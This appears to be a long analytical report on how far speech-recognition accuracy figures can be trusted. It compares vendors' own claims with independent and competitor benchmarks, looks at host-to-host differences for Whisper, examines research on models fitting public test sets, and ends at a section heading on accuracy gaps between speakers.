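Companies other than the developer can run an open model and sell access to it, and its accuracy can differ from one host to another. In the November figures from Artificial Analysis, Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 4.1% when fal.ai hosted it, 4.5% at Together AI and 10.1% at Replicate. That six-point gap is wider than the range of the 65 entries that make up the bulk of the list. Replicate's version was also the slowest and most expensive of the three. The problem doesn't seem to lie with Replicate as a whole, because it also offers a faster version, Incredibly Fast Whisper, which had a WER of 5.7%.

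Hosts can change several things without changing the model's name:

- **Compression.** A model is a very large set of numbers, and a host can save memory and time by storing each with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. The rounding slightly alters the model's calculations and can change a word where two candidates were nearly tied.
- **Decoding settings.** The model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. The simplest method always takes the likeliest one. Beam search keeps several partial transcripts going and picks the one with the best overall score, while sampling introduces some chance.
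- **How long files are cut up.** Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, so the host's software must divide anything longer. A cut in the middle of a word can garble it, and badly joined pieces can repeat or lose text.
- **Cleaning the audio.** Some hosts may filter noise or remove stretches that their software takes for silence, which can delete quiet speech.

In *Why Your ASR Benchmark Isn't Telling You the Whole Truth*, the Austrian software company CASABLANCA tested compression and decoding methods on Whisper Large v3, using 1,000 clips from a public German collection. Compression made only a small difference, with 8-bit versions slightly ahead of more heavily compressed ones, and the decoding method mattered little. Removing punctuation before scoring had the largest effect, up to five points. Punctuation can't explain the gaps between hosts, though, because Artificial Analysis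 scores every host's transcripts by the same rules.

That leaves how files are cut and audio is cleaned as the likelier causes of the large gap, though nobody outside Replicate can confirm it. CASABLANCA points out that hosts rarely publish their settings or even the exact version of the model they run. Earnings calls carry a quarter of the index's weight, so they could explain the entire six-point gap between Replicate and fal.ai only if Replicate's error rate on them were roughly 24 points higher than fal.ai's. Cutting off about a quarter of each call would be enough. Some of the firm's own recordings also run past 30 seconds, so a smaller fault affecting all long files could produce the same gap.

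A published score for "Whisper" measures one host's way of running the model. A buyer should test the host they plan to use, including with files as long as the ones it will have to handle.

### What has changed since 2023

In the lecture study of June 2023, the average WER on English recordings was 7.0%. Individual transcripts had WERs from 0% to 53.8%, even though the researchers had avoided poor audio. Seven systems each produced the best transcript for at least one of the thirty recordings. The researchers also reviewed fifteen earlier comparisons by academics and vendors, and found that nine different providers had come first.

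Whisper did best overall in that study, ahead of every commercial service. The version tested, Whisper Large v2, had a WER of 4.1% on Artificial Analysis's list in November 2026, and 37 of the other 67 entries had a lower one. Several of the companies now near the top, including ElevenLabs, Zoom, Mistral and Alibaba, were not in the 2023 study. The best service still depends on the recordings. In February 2026, Scribe v2 led on two of the three sets in Artificial Analysis's index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on the third.

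Tests of live transcription have become more realistic. The lecture study, *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, sent audio to live services faster than anyone speaks. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a separate ranking for live services that uses the same eight hours of recordings as its main index, so the error rates are directly comparable. Its software plays the audio in real time, normally in slices of 20 milliseconds, and measures how long the final text takes to arrive after the speaker stops. A live service can often gain accuracy by waiting longer, so its error rate is hard to interpret without the delay.

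## Do vendors' own figures agree with independent ones?

In 2017 Google announced at its developer conference that its speech recognition had a word error rate (WER) of 4.9%, down from 8.5% the year before. Built In, a technology news site, later compared that figure with an audit by Stanford researchers, who tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 2,000 clips from recorded interviews. The five services had an average WER of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Even the lower average is nearly four times Google's figure. It isn't clear how Google ran its test or whose speech it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from the recordings.

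Companies that claimed their software had caught up with people did name the recordings they tested it on. In October 2016 Microsoft announced "human parity" because its system had matched the 5.9% error rate of professional transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. On calls between friends and relatives, both had error rates of about 11%. IBM then hired other transcribers and put the human error rate on the Switchboard calls at 5.1%, so whether software had reached parity depended on which transcribers it was compared with. Allison Koenecke, who worked on the Stanford audit, told Built In that early collections such as Switchboard skewed heavily toward white speakers from the middle of the United States.

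### AssemblyAI's comparison of fifteen systems

Some vendors now publish much more about their tests. AssemblyAI's comparison of 14 November 2026 covers 15 systems, two of which are its own, the new AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 and the older Universal-3.5 Pro. The company sent the same audio to every vendor's public service and scored all the transcripts with Whisper's normaliser. On ten test sets with clean references, average WERs ranged from 5.0% to 9.8%. STT-3.7 had the best average rank across all the measures.

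The test has features that a buyer should look for in any vendor's comparison. AssemblyAI resamples the audio files many times, measures the difference between two systems on each resample, and uses those differences to calculate a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, it calls the result a tie. On the clean sets, four systems tie within 0.3 points: Universal-3.5 Pro, Cohere Transcribe, STT-3.7 and Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2.

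AssemblyAI also publishes comparisons in which competitors do better. Amazon's service beat STT-3.7 on simulated doctor's appointments (7.9% against 9.8%), and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 beat it on CORAAL, a set of interviews with speakers of African American English (7.0% against 7.5%). In a separate test on details such as names, dates and phone numbers, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe missed slightly fewer on average than Universal-3.5 Pro (14.5% against 15.2%).

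AssemblyAI still chooses the recordings, scoring rules, settings and date of each run. Of the 17 sets with verbatim references, eight are identifiable collections, such as CORAAL and the AMI meetings. The company describes the other nine only by their content, such as webinars or dictated email addresses, so outsiders can't rerun the test on them. STT-3.7 leads Scribe v2 by 0.2 points on the eight identifiable sets and by 1.0 point on the other nine, so those nine account for about five-sixths of its overall lead on verbatim references.

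The clean sets show the opposite pattern. STT-3.7 has the lowest average on the four identifiable sets but only the sixth lowest on the other six. If AssemblyAI picked its unnamed recordings to favor its new model, it did so in only one of the two tables.

AssemblyAI's comparison also leaves out vendors whose terms of service bar competitors from publishing benchmarks, so it doesn't show buyers how well those services would have done.

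### One system at 1.5% and 34.4%

In September 2026, AssemblyAI tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, and on CORAAL, using the same public service for both. The WER was 1.5% on the clean half of LibriSpeech and 34.4% on CORAAL. A customer who knew only the first figure would expect one or two errors per hundred words, but the CORAAL test produced about 34.

The audiobook figure is little help in judging any of the systems, because all fifteen had error rates between 1.3% and 2.8% on those recordings, including ones that did badly elsewhere. CORAAL was harder for every system, but GPT-4o Transcribe, as AssemblyAI ran it, had an error rate of 34.4%, while the other fourteen scored between 7.0% and 13.1%.

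The contrast doesn't show that African American English caused the errors, because the audiobooks are read aloud and the interviews are conversation. AssemblyAI also scored the audiobooks against clean references and the interviews against verbatim ones. To isolate the effect of dialect, a tester would need similar interviews with other speakers, as in the Stanford audit.

Other results from the same comparison suggest that something else went wrong. GPT-4o Transcribe did even worse on the AMI meetings, which have nothing to do with African American English, with a WER of 36.9%. On a set of long CORAAL interviews its WER was 20.0%, some 14 points lower than on the shorter recordings. It may handle short pieces of conversation badly, for instance by skipping some or by mistaking their language, since AssemblyAI left language detection on. Tidying up the speakers' hesitations can't be the whole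 explanation, because the system's WER was 10.4% on a set of hesitant speech with verbatim references. A breakdown of the errors into substitutions, deletions and insertions would help settle the question, but AssemblyAI doesn't give one.

AMI and the shorter CORAAL recordings also account for much of GPT-4o Transcribe's last place on verbatim references. Its average error rate is 13.1% over all 17 sets and would be 10.1% without those two.

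### Soniox's report

Soniox (2025), a vendor of speech recognition, compared its own service with nine competitors in March 2025. For each of 60 languages it took 45 to 70 minutes of audio from YouTube and had people transcribe it and check the transcripts twice. Soniox had the lowest error rate in 56 of the 60 languages. The exceptions were Afrikaans, Basque, Kazakh and Swahili. In English the results were as follows:

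| Provider and model | WER on English |
|---|---|
| Soniox (stt-async-preview) | 6.5% |
| AssemblyAI (best) | 9.3% |
| Speechmatics (enhanced) | 9.3% |
| Azure (default) | 9.4% |
| Deepgram (Nova-3) | 9.9% |
| NVIDIA | 10.1% |
| OpenAI (Whisper Large v3) | 10.5% |
| ElevenLabs (Scribe v1) | 11.1% |
| Amazon (default) | 11.4% |
| Google (long) | 18.2% |

An hour of speech contains roughly 9,000 words, so the gap between 9.3% and 9.9% is about 54 errors. Soniox gives no confidence intervals, and with so little audio the order of the middle providers could easily be chance. Soniox's own lead of 2.8 points, or about 250 errors, is harder to attribute to chance, but the company chose the videos.

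AssemblyAI ranks a later Soniox model, stt-async-v5, seventh of 15. This doesn't contradict Soniox's own result, because Soniox tested a preview model on YouTube videos and AssemblyAI tested its successor eighteen months later on other recordings. Soniox's rank also depends heavily on which of AssemblyAI's test sets are averaged, and a vendor could honestly report either of the following results. On the four identifiable sets with clean references, Soniox's average is 13th of 15, mainly because of a WER of 13.8% on Common Voice, a set of sentences that volunteers read aloud. On the six sets that AssemblyAI describes only by content, Soniox's average is the best, just ahead of AssemblyAI's own Universal-3.5 Pro.

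### Launch claims

ElevenLabs, Deepgram and OpenAI each announced a new model in early 2025 with a favourable error rate. Von Känel, in *Meet Scribe*, calls ElevenLabs' first model the most accurate in the world and gives its English accuracy as 96.7%, a WER of 3.3%. Gülen (2025) rounded this up in the headline *ElevenLabs' new speech-to-text model claims 97% accuracy*. ElevenLabs had tested the model on Common Voice and FLEURS, both collections of sentences that people read aloud.

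Artificial Analysis measured the error rate of ElevenLabs' Scribe model at 7.7%, more than double the figure ElevenLabs had published. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs' Scribe model can transcribe the world's fastest speaker* treats this result as validation of the company's claims, and it did support the claim of first place, since the next best system was about a point behind.

Deepgram tested Nova-3 on its own recordings. Francisco, in *Introducing Nova-3 Speech-to-Text API*, reports a WER of 5.26% on recorded audio, against 10% for the best competitor. The test covered 2,703 files, nearly 82 hours in all, from settings such as drive-throughs, phone calls and air traffic control. The 5.26% is a median, so half the files had a higher error rate. Speech Technology's *Deepgram Introduces Nova-3 Speech-to-Text Model* attributes the figure to "independent benchmarking", although Deepgram ran the test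 itself.

OpenAI's *Introducing our next-generation audio models*, which announced GPT-4o Transcribe, reports lower error rates than those of earlier models on several tests and highlights FLEURS. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's new voice AI models gpt-4o-transcribe let you add speech* reports that OpenAI's English error rate was below Scribe's 3.3%.

### The same services under several testers

The table gives English error rates for five vendors' services. AssemblyAI reports two averages, one for clean and one for verbatim references. An asterisk marks a figure for a version other than the one in the vendor's own column.

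| Service | Vendor's own figure | Competitor's figure | Independent figure (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 3.3% (Feb 2025) | 11.1% (Soniox, Mar 2025) | 7.7% (early 2025), 3.2% (Feb 2026) |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.26%, median (early 2025) | 9.9% (Soniox, Mar 2025); 8.4% clean, 9.8% verbatim (AssemblyAI, Sept 2026) | 5.2% (Nov 2026) |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | below 3.3% (Mar 2025) | 5.5% clean, 13.1% verbatim (AssemblyAI, Sept 2026) | 4.0% (Nov 2026) |
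| Soniox | 6.5% (preview model, Mar 2025) | 6.3% clean, 9.1% verbatim* (v5, AssemblyAI, Sept 2026) | 3.8%* (v5, Nov 2026) |
| AssemblyAI | 5.2% clean, 6.5% verbatim (STT-3.7, Nov 2026) | 9.3%* ("best" model, Soniox, Mar 2025) | 2.5% (STT-3.7, Nov 2026) |

No two figures in the same row come from the same recordings, so none can directly confirm or refute another. Deepgram's 5.26% for Nova-3 is the median across its own files, while Artificial Analysis's 5.2% is a weighted mean over other audio, so their closeness does not show that they agree. Figures from the same tester and date are comparable, such as Soniox's measurements of 9.9% for Nova-3 and 11.1% for Scribe v1.

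A vendor's own figure is also not always the lowest. AssemblyAI measured error rates of 5.2% and 6.5% for STT-3.7, at least twice the independent figure of 2.5%, because it used harder recordings. The competitor's figure is the highest in every row of the table.

Testers agree much more closely on the difference between two systems than on the error rate of either. One example is ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and Deepgram's Nova-3, which three testers ran in the second half of 2026. One of the testers, Superwhisper, is a dictation app that offers both models, and it measured them on the same eight test sets.

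| Tester | Scribe v2 | Nova-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superwhisper, eight sets | 7.5% | 10.1% | 2.6 points |
| AssemblyAI, clean references | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.0 points |
| AssemblyAI, verbatim references | 7.2% | 9.8% | 2.6 points |
| Artificial Analysis | 2.2% | 5.2% | 3.0 points |

Scribe v2's highest error rate in these results is more than three times its lowest, but its lead over the other model stays between two and three percentage points. Neither AssemblyAI nor Artificial Analysis sells either model, and AssemblyAI competes with both. For recorded English, a buyer can be fairly confident that Scribe v2 is the more accurate of the two, but can't tell from these results what error rate to expect.

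This doesn't always work. GPT-4o Transcribe is ahead of Nova-3 on Artificial Analysis's list and on AssemblyAI's clean references, but behind it on AssemblyAI's verbatim references, even without GPT-4o Transcribe's two worst test sets.

### When a vendor quotes an outside test

Vendors also publicise independent results that favour them. In February 2026 Soniox (2026) announced that an independent benchmark had validated its aim of building the most accurate and fastest speech software. The benchmark came from Daily, the company behind the voice-agent toolkit Pipecat. It uses 1,000 short recordings and a score called semantic WER. Daily's *Benchmarking STT for Voice Agents* explains that ordinary WER counts "gonna" for "going to" as two errors, though the difference doesn't matter to a language model reading the transcript. Semantic WER counts only errors that would change the meaning for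 such a model, as judged by another language model.

Soniox's *Speech-to-text benchmarks* (2026), updated in November, puts its live model stt-rt-v6 first on that test with a semantic WER of 0.74%. Nova-3 scores 1.32%, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime 3.05% and GPT-4o Transcribe 3.10%.

Five months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found Soniox's live service the least accurate it tested, with an ordinary WER of 11.9%. Scribe v2 Realtime was the second most accurate in that test, at 3.64%, but is 18th of 23 on the Pipecat list. The Soniox versions probably differ, and so do the recordings and the score, so the 0.74% and the 11.9% can't be compared. Soniox's page doesn't mention the earlier result.

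AssemblyAI rates Soniox's accuracy more highly than Artificial Analysis does. In a report on live transcription dated 20 November 2026, AssemblyAI measured an error rate of 6.0% for Soniox's v6 on calls to voice agents, which ranked it fourth of 26 systems. An earlier Soniox version ranked sixth, at 6.8%. Artificial Analysis tells each live service to finish its transcript the moment the speaker stops, and Soniox did so in 0.06 seconds, among the fastest. Answering so quickly may have reduced its accuracy, but the published results aren't enough to confirm that.

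### Why the figures differ, and by how much

The choice of recordings has the largest effect on the error rate, from a few percentage points to tens of points, so a vendor can produce very different figures for the same system. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* gives GPT-Live-Transcribe an error rate of 19.70% on Common Voice in 22 languages and 9.60% on a set of real-world recordings in nine languages. The two tests differ in languages as well as recordings, but OpenAI could have presented either figure as its main result.

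The style of the reference transcript can change an error rate by several points. AssemblyAI has one set of webinars with clean references and another with verbatim ones. STT-3.7 scored 9.2% on the clean set, eighth of 15, and 2.8% on the verbatim set, first of 15. Scribe v2's error rate was also 6.4 points lower on the verbatim set, probably because both models write down hesitations and repeats. Mistakes in the references can matter about as much, as the previous section showed with Artificial Analysis's corrections.

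Those corrections probably explain much of why Scribe v1's error rate on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 7.7% to 3.2% in a year, with no announced improvement to the model. Artificial Analysis also changed its recordings and scoring rules, and ElevenLabs may have changed the model.

Normalisation usually changes English word error rates (WER) by about a point or a little more. Soniox removed only punctuation and capitals in its 2025 report, so writing "12" where the reference had "twelve" counted as an error. In the 2023 study of lecture recordings, going from rules like these to a full set lowered the average WER by 1.1 points. A change of that size would not erase Soniox's 2.8-point lead in English unless fuller normalisation helped its competitors much more than average, but it could easily reorder the providers with WERs between 9.3% and 10.5%.

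Settings can affect error rates more than the choice of vendor does. In the dictation study, turning on ElevenLabs' clean-up option cut its WER against the intended text by nearly eight points. AssemblyAI ran its competitors at default settings, which many customers use but a careful one would not choose. In its report on live transcription, it gave its own models extra help. For each call, it gave STT-3.7-Realtime-Agent a list of up to 50 words that included the names and technical terms in the reference transcript.

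With that list, AssemblyAI's model got 5.9% of names wrong, against 12.5% for Soniox's v6 at default settings. AssemblyAI states that the list cut errors on names by 42.1%, so without it the model would have got about 10.2% wrong, and its lead over Soniox would have been 2.3 points instead of 6.6. The company discloses all this in a note and charts the results without the list. A clinic could supply its doctors' names, but it wouldn't have a list made from what each caller was about to say.

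The versions tested also matter. AssemblyAI's English error rates date from September for its competitors and from November for its new model. By 24 November Artificial Analysis was listing newer models from ElevenLabs, Mistral, OpenAI and Gladia, with WERs 0.3 to 1.4 points lower than those of the versions in AssemblyAI's comparison. OpenAI's newer model was 0.7 points lower, the same improvement that The Decoder's *GPT-Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs, Google or Mistral* reports from its launch.

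Testers can also use "error rate" for different calculations. A median ignores how bad the worst files are. The system in the earlier example that ruined six voicemail messages in a hundred had a mean WER of 6% but would have a median of 0%. Semantic WER is normally much lower than ordinary WER on the same transcripts, and it depends on which judge scores them. According to Soniox, the language model that used to score the Pipecat test gave error rates about 15% higher than the current one.

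AssemblyAI also treats failed files differently, leaving out any file for which a service returned no transcript, as long as the service handled at least 90% of the set. If a service returned nothing for files containing 8% of the words and had a WER of 6% on the rest, its published figure would be 6%, but counting the missing words as deletions would make it 13.5%. This rule can only help services that fail on some files, and most of the systems in the comparison belong to AssemblyAI's competitors.

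### What a buyer can infer

A vendor's first place in its own test is weak evidence that its service is the most accurate. If ten services were equally accurate overall but each did best on a different tenth of all possible test sets, every vendor could find a set on which it led, and none would have a reason to publish its results on the others. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company that sells to call centres will collect call-centre recordings, train on similar ones and test on what it believes its customers need.

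A vendor's ranking of its competitors can be more useful than its ranking of itself. AssemblyAI has less at stake in whether Amazon's service beats Deepgram's than in whether its own beats both, though it still chooses the recordings. Thirteen systems appear under matching names in AssemblyAI's comparison and on Artificial Analysis's independent list. Among these, Soniox's v5 model ranks seventh in AssemblyAI's comparison and sixth on the independent list, so AssemblyAI doesn't seem to have treated Soniox unfairly.

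Results that hurt the vendor publishing them deserve extra weight. AssemblyAI had an incentive to show that STT-3.7 improved on its predecessor, so its finding that the new model is no better on clean references is more credible than its finding that the model leads elsewhere. Soniox's report that it did not come first in Swahili deserves extra weight for the same reason.

An absolute error rate, whoever publishes it, doesn't reliably predict accuracy on a customer's own audio. Someone transcribing interviews shouldn't expect GPT-4o Transcribe to get either 34.4% or 1.5% of the words wrong, but the higher figure is a good reason to test the service on interviews before buying it.

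Vendors sometimes make the same point themselves. Soniox's *Compare speech-to-text APIs live, on your own audio* warns that "a provider that wins on one recording can lose on the next". Soniox's comparison tool sends a user's audio to several vendors at once and shows the transcripts side by side without scoring them. Soniox has published the code, so a buyer who doesn't want to rely on a vendor's website can run the comparison with their own accounts. Reading a few transcripts would quickly expose a service that loses a third of the words, but it won't separate two services whose error rates are a point apart.

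## Do high scores on public test sets carry over to new recordings?

Because the Open ASR Leaderboard's main test sets are public, developers can tune a system to those files. Benchmark fitting means scoring well by learning the patterns of a public test set rather than by transcribing better.

In August 2026, the voice-software company Hume AI published *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study of benchmark fitting in 11 open models. The researchers looked for places where the audio alone could not lead a system to the exact reference transcript, and checked whether the models produced it anyway. Hume AI runs its own private test, so it gains if people distrust public ones, but it has published its code and the models' raw transcripts so others can check the work.

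### Copying mistakes in the reference

VoxPopuli, the collection of speeches from the European Parliament, has many mistakes in its reference transcripts. To find them, Lebryk and colleagues used the four of the 11 models whose transcripts stayed closest to the sounds in the recordings, and flagged a reference wherever all four disagreed with it in the same way. They found 1,113 probable mistakes, which affected 745 clips (about 40%) and roughly 3% of the reference words. In the clips that human annotators had already corrected, 93% of the flags matched their corrections.

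In one VoxPopuli recording, the speaker opens with "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript begins at "Mr President". Six of the 11 models also left out the thanks. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts routinely omit it, and on a set of such openings, five of those six models never wrote it and the sixth did so 6% of the time. When the researchers cut the audio down to the opening, the same six models wrote the thanks in 67–100% of cases, so they were able to recognize the words. Microsoft's Phi-4 never included the thanks when transcribing whole clips but did so 61% of the time when asked to translate the clips into Spanish.

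Across all the flagged mistakes, these six models reproduced the wrong text 18–30% of the time, and the other five did so 2–9% of the time. The six also had the lowest word error rates (WERs) on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, while the others had rates of 6.5% or higher. On a smaller set of mistakes that human annotators had marked, all the models reproduced the wrong text more often, with rates of 38–52% for the six and 7–19% for the others.

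### Filling in silenced numbers

The researchers also replaced numbers in the recordings with silence. They chose numbers because these can rarely be guessed from the surrounding words, and they silenced every repeat of the number in the clip. An accurate transcript would therefore leave the number out.

*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a test of 11 models on a VoxPopuli clip in which a speaker refers to the 2011 draft budget. When "2011" was silenced, one model still wrote it. The clip's reference transcript also contains an error: it has "more than 1 amendments" where the speaker says "one thousand six hundred". Four models made the same error, writing "1" or "one".

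When numbers were silenced in recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, some of the strongest models still wrote the missing number in 30–40% of cases. On VoxPopuli, the rate was high mainly for Cohere Transcribe, which recovered 27% of the silenced numbers. Its rate rose to 36% on the numbers that were hardest to guess from the text, so guessing is a poor explanation.

A model can still pick up legitimate clues from the rest of the sentence. To measure how much the audio helped, Lebryk and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave the right number when it heard the rest of the clip with the probability it gave when the whole clip was silent:

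$$\lambda = \frac{\log p(\text{number} \mid \text{clip}) - \log p(\text{number} \mid \text{silence})}{\text{characters in the number}}$$

They then had a synthetic voice read the same sentences, again with the number silenced, so the wording gave the same legitimate clues. Cohere's λ fell from 1.52 on the real recordings to 0.54 with the synthetic voice. For a four-digit year, that difference makes the right answer roughly fifty times more likely on the real recording. Whisper Large v3's λ rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech does not in itself make numbers harder to recover.

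### Matching the test set's spelling

Some words have two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's use "Mister", and LibriSpeech contains both "any one" and "anyone". The researchers calculated how often each model matched the reference for each spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always writes "Mr" gets 0%, and one that chooses at random can't reliably get above 50%.

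Six of the 11 models scored clearly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and some of those scored near 90%. Eight scored above 50% on "any one" and "anyone", a harder test because the model has to tell one audiobook from another.

This is the weakest evidence of the three. The usual normalisation rules treat "Mr" and "Mister" as equivalent, so switching between them doesn't improve a score. The wording of a recording can also give legitimate clues to the expected spelling. Parliamentary speeches don't sound like novels, and a careful human typist might take a hint from the other old-fashioned phrases that probably appear in a book that uses "any one".

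### What sets it off

A model might omit "Thank you" because it fails to recognise the phrase, because it tends to drop courtesies, or because it has memorised the sentence. In any of those cases, it should make the same mistake when someone else reads the same words. Lebryk and colleagues therefore used speech synthesis to produce the sentences in other voices, and kept only the clips that at least one model transcribed perfectly.

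Six of the 11 models left out the thanks when transcribing the original "Thank you, Mr President" clip, and five did so with a clone of the speaker's voice. Only Phi-4 did so with a clone of a parliamentary speaker recorded after every model's training data ended, and none did with a generic synthetic voice. Across all the flagged mistakes, clones of speakers from the test set triggered about as much copying as the real recordings. Generic voices triggered much less for many models, and clones of new speakers often came close to the generic level. The models seem to respond to how the test recordings sound, not only to the words in them.

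The researchers could also stop the copying without changing the disputed words, by adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a clip. Adding eight seconds from another VoxPopuli clip did not affect the copying. The table gives the share of wrong references that each model reproduced on the original clips, on the same clips with conversation added, and on real parliamentary recordings from June 2026, whose references contain the same kind of mistakes.

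| Model | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli plus conversation | June 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 4% | 10% |
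| Mistral Voxtral Mini 3B | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi Audio 7B | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

On VoxPopuli, the share of the mistakes that the top six models copied was on average about 17 percentage points higher than for the other five. On the June recordings, the difference was about 4 points. The gap narrowed partly because most of the other five copied a larger share on the new recordings, and it isn't clear why. Phi-4 copied as much on the new recordings as on the old ones, so it may have learned how parliamentary transcripts are usually written.

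In three of the models (Cohere Transcribe, Canary Qwen and Parakeet), the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the VoxPopuli sound. Removing it cut the copying by 82–92%. The models then transcribed the flagged clips more accurately, with error rates 25–40% lower against the corrected references, but their error rates against the test's original references rose.

These results don't establish that any developer trained on the test recordings. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in its training set on Hugging Face, but the models copied mistakes no more often from those speakers (22%) than from the rest (26%). The developers may have trained on other parliamentary speeches with the same transcription habits, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on the leaderboard. Four of the models that copied most had less training data than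 Whisper or Qwen3-ASR, as far as public information shows, so training on a small amount of data similar to the test set may be part of the cause. Lebryk and colleagues leave the question open and ask developers to disclose more about their training data.

### How much it can move a ranking

If about 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words are wrong, a perfect transcript would have a WER of about 3%, and a system could score lower only by reproducing some of those errors. VoxPopuli was one of eight equally weighted sets in the leaderboard's March 2026 average, so the errors could change a system's average by up to about 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the 0.21 points that separated the top four systems.

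No tested model copied all the mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. Cohere Transcribe copied 30% of them, which would lower its error rate on VoxPopuli by about 0.9 points. Whisper Large v3 copied 2%, which would lower its rate by less than 0.1 points. The difference between these reductions is about 0.1 points on the eight-set average. That equals the gap between first and third place in March, but it is a small part of Cohere's two-point lead over Whisper.

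Copying matters more to the VoxPopuli ranking itself. By the same calculation, copying gave the six models that did it most an average advantage of about 0.5 points over the other five, and the two groups' error rates were at least 0.7 points apart. These estimates cover only the mistakes the panel could find. A model that recognises the test set may also gain on unclear words where the reference is right, as the results for the silenced numbers suggest.

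The leaderboard has since changed to corrected references. Speech Technology's report on a new leader in the ranking lists seven English test sets, including the cleaned version of VoxPopuli. Systems that reproduce the old transcription errors now lose points.

Lebryk and colleagues tested only open models, so extending their findings to commercial services is an inference. Vendors have the same reasons to want a good score, and there is one hint that some services fit the test too. Google's Chirp 2 did worse on the speeches after Artificial Analysis corrected the references, as it would if it had been matching some of the mistakes in the old ones. Other differences between the systems could also explain the drop. The leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab where buyers can look up the results of the wrong-reference and spelling tests for the systems it covers.

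### Results on recordings that developers haven't seen

Hume AI has also compared about 40 systems, including commercial services, on private recordings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) used about 17 hours of English in four sets: accented speech, emotional speech, speech over noise or music, and conversation. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average WER, 6.72%. The best open model was Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, with 7.43%. It finished ahead of Cohere Transcribe, which had beaten it by a third of a percentage point on the leaderboard in March.

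The order changed again on conversation alone. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER, 6.45%, followed by Google's Chirp 3 with 7.05% and Scribe v2 with 7.32%. The median WER was 9.64% and the highest was 31.54%. Ayllon and colleagues conclude that scores on clean public recordings are least useful for predicting accuracy on conversation.

Fitting to benchmarks may explain some of this change in ranking, but harder recordings would change the ranking anyway. Canary Qwen, which copied more mistakes than any model except Cohere's, was among the systems that did disproportionately well on conversation. A model fitted to a benchmark can still be good, even though its public score overstates how good. The private references may also be biased, because people made them by correcting a model's draft transcripts. Any small errors they missed would favour systems similar to that model.

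### The leaderboard's private test sets

Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that no developer trained on the leaderboard's test sets. They rely partly on using several sets, since a system trained on one would do suspiciously well on it. As another safeguard, they included TED talks, whose licence forbids commercial use, but these are no longer among the seven sets in the main English average.

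In May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 private test sets, about 30 hours in all, from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. Hugging Face runs the private recordings itself when a developer submits a model. Appen says that its editors correct the weaker parts of each transcript and that senior auditors then review all of them against a style guide. The sets break down as follows:

| Accent | Read from a script | Conversation |
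|---|---|---|
| American | 2 sets, 3.9 hours | 3 sets, 12.1 hours |
| British | 1 set, 2.4 hours | 1 set, 6.0 hours |
| Indian | 1 set, 1.0 hour | 1 set, 1.4 hours |
| Australian | 1 set, 1.4 hours | none |
| Canadian | 1 set, 1.5 hours | none |

Hugging Face publishes five averages from these sets. The overall figure is the mean of the Appen and DataoceanAI averages, so each company counts for half, though DataoceanAI supplied nearly twice as many hours. The scripted, conversational, US and non-US figures each average all the sets of that kind with equal weight.

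Comparing the US and non-US averages can be misleading, because three of the five American sets are conversations, compared with two of the six others. Suppose a system's WER is 4% on scripted speech and 10% on conversation, whatever the accent. It would average 7.6% on the US sets and 6.0% on the others, and so appear worse at American accents. A system that is worse at other accents could show no gap. Readers can't correct for this, because Hugging Face withholds the score on each set to stop developers from targeting a particular accent or supplier.

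The suppliers also have a conflict of interest. In a comment on the announcement, Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, pointed out that both companies sell speech data to developers for training, and urged caution about mixing their recordings into the evaluation. Chu added that the leaderboard was missing good open datasets whose creators have no sales teams to promote them. Appen (2026) describes itself as a provider of data for the whole "AI lifecycle", with customers in technology and other industries.

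Hugging Face had anticipated part of the objection. It asked both companies not to give the test recordings to their clients, but conceded that a developer who bought similar recordings from one of them could still have an advantage. Using more than one supplier should limit that advantage, and Hugging Face invited others to contribute. Bezzam and another company, Liva AI, wrote November's announcement of the Egyptian and Nigerian sets. In reply to Chu, one of the maintainers agreed completely that caution was needed, and said this was why the default average leaves out the private sets. The maintainer added that anyone can propose a dataset on the project's GitHub page.

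Leaving the private sets out of the default ranking prevents developers from improving their position by buying data from the suppliers. As a result, the ranking most visitors see still depends entirely on recordings that every developer can download.

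## How much does accuracy vary between speakers of the same language, and is the gap closing?

Much of the research on how accuracy differs between speakers builds on the Stanford audit mentioned earlier, which found average word error rates (WERs) of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

### The audit of 2020

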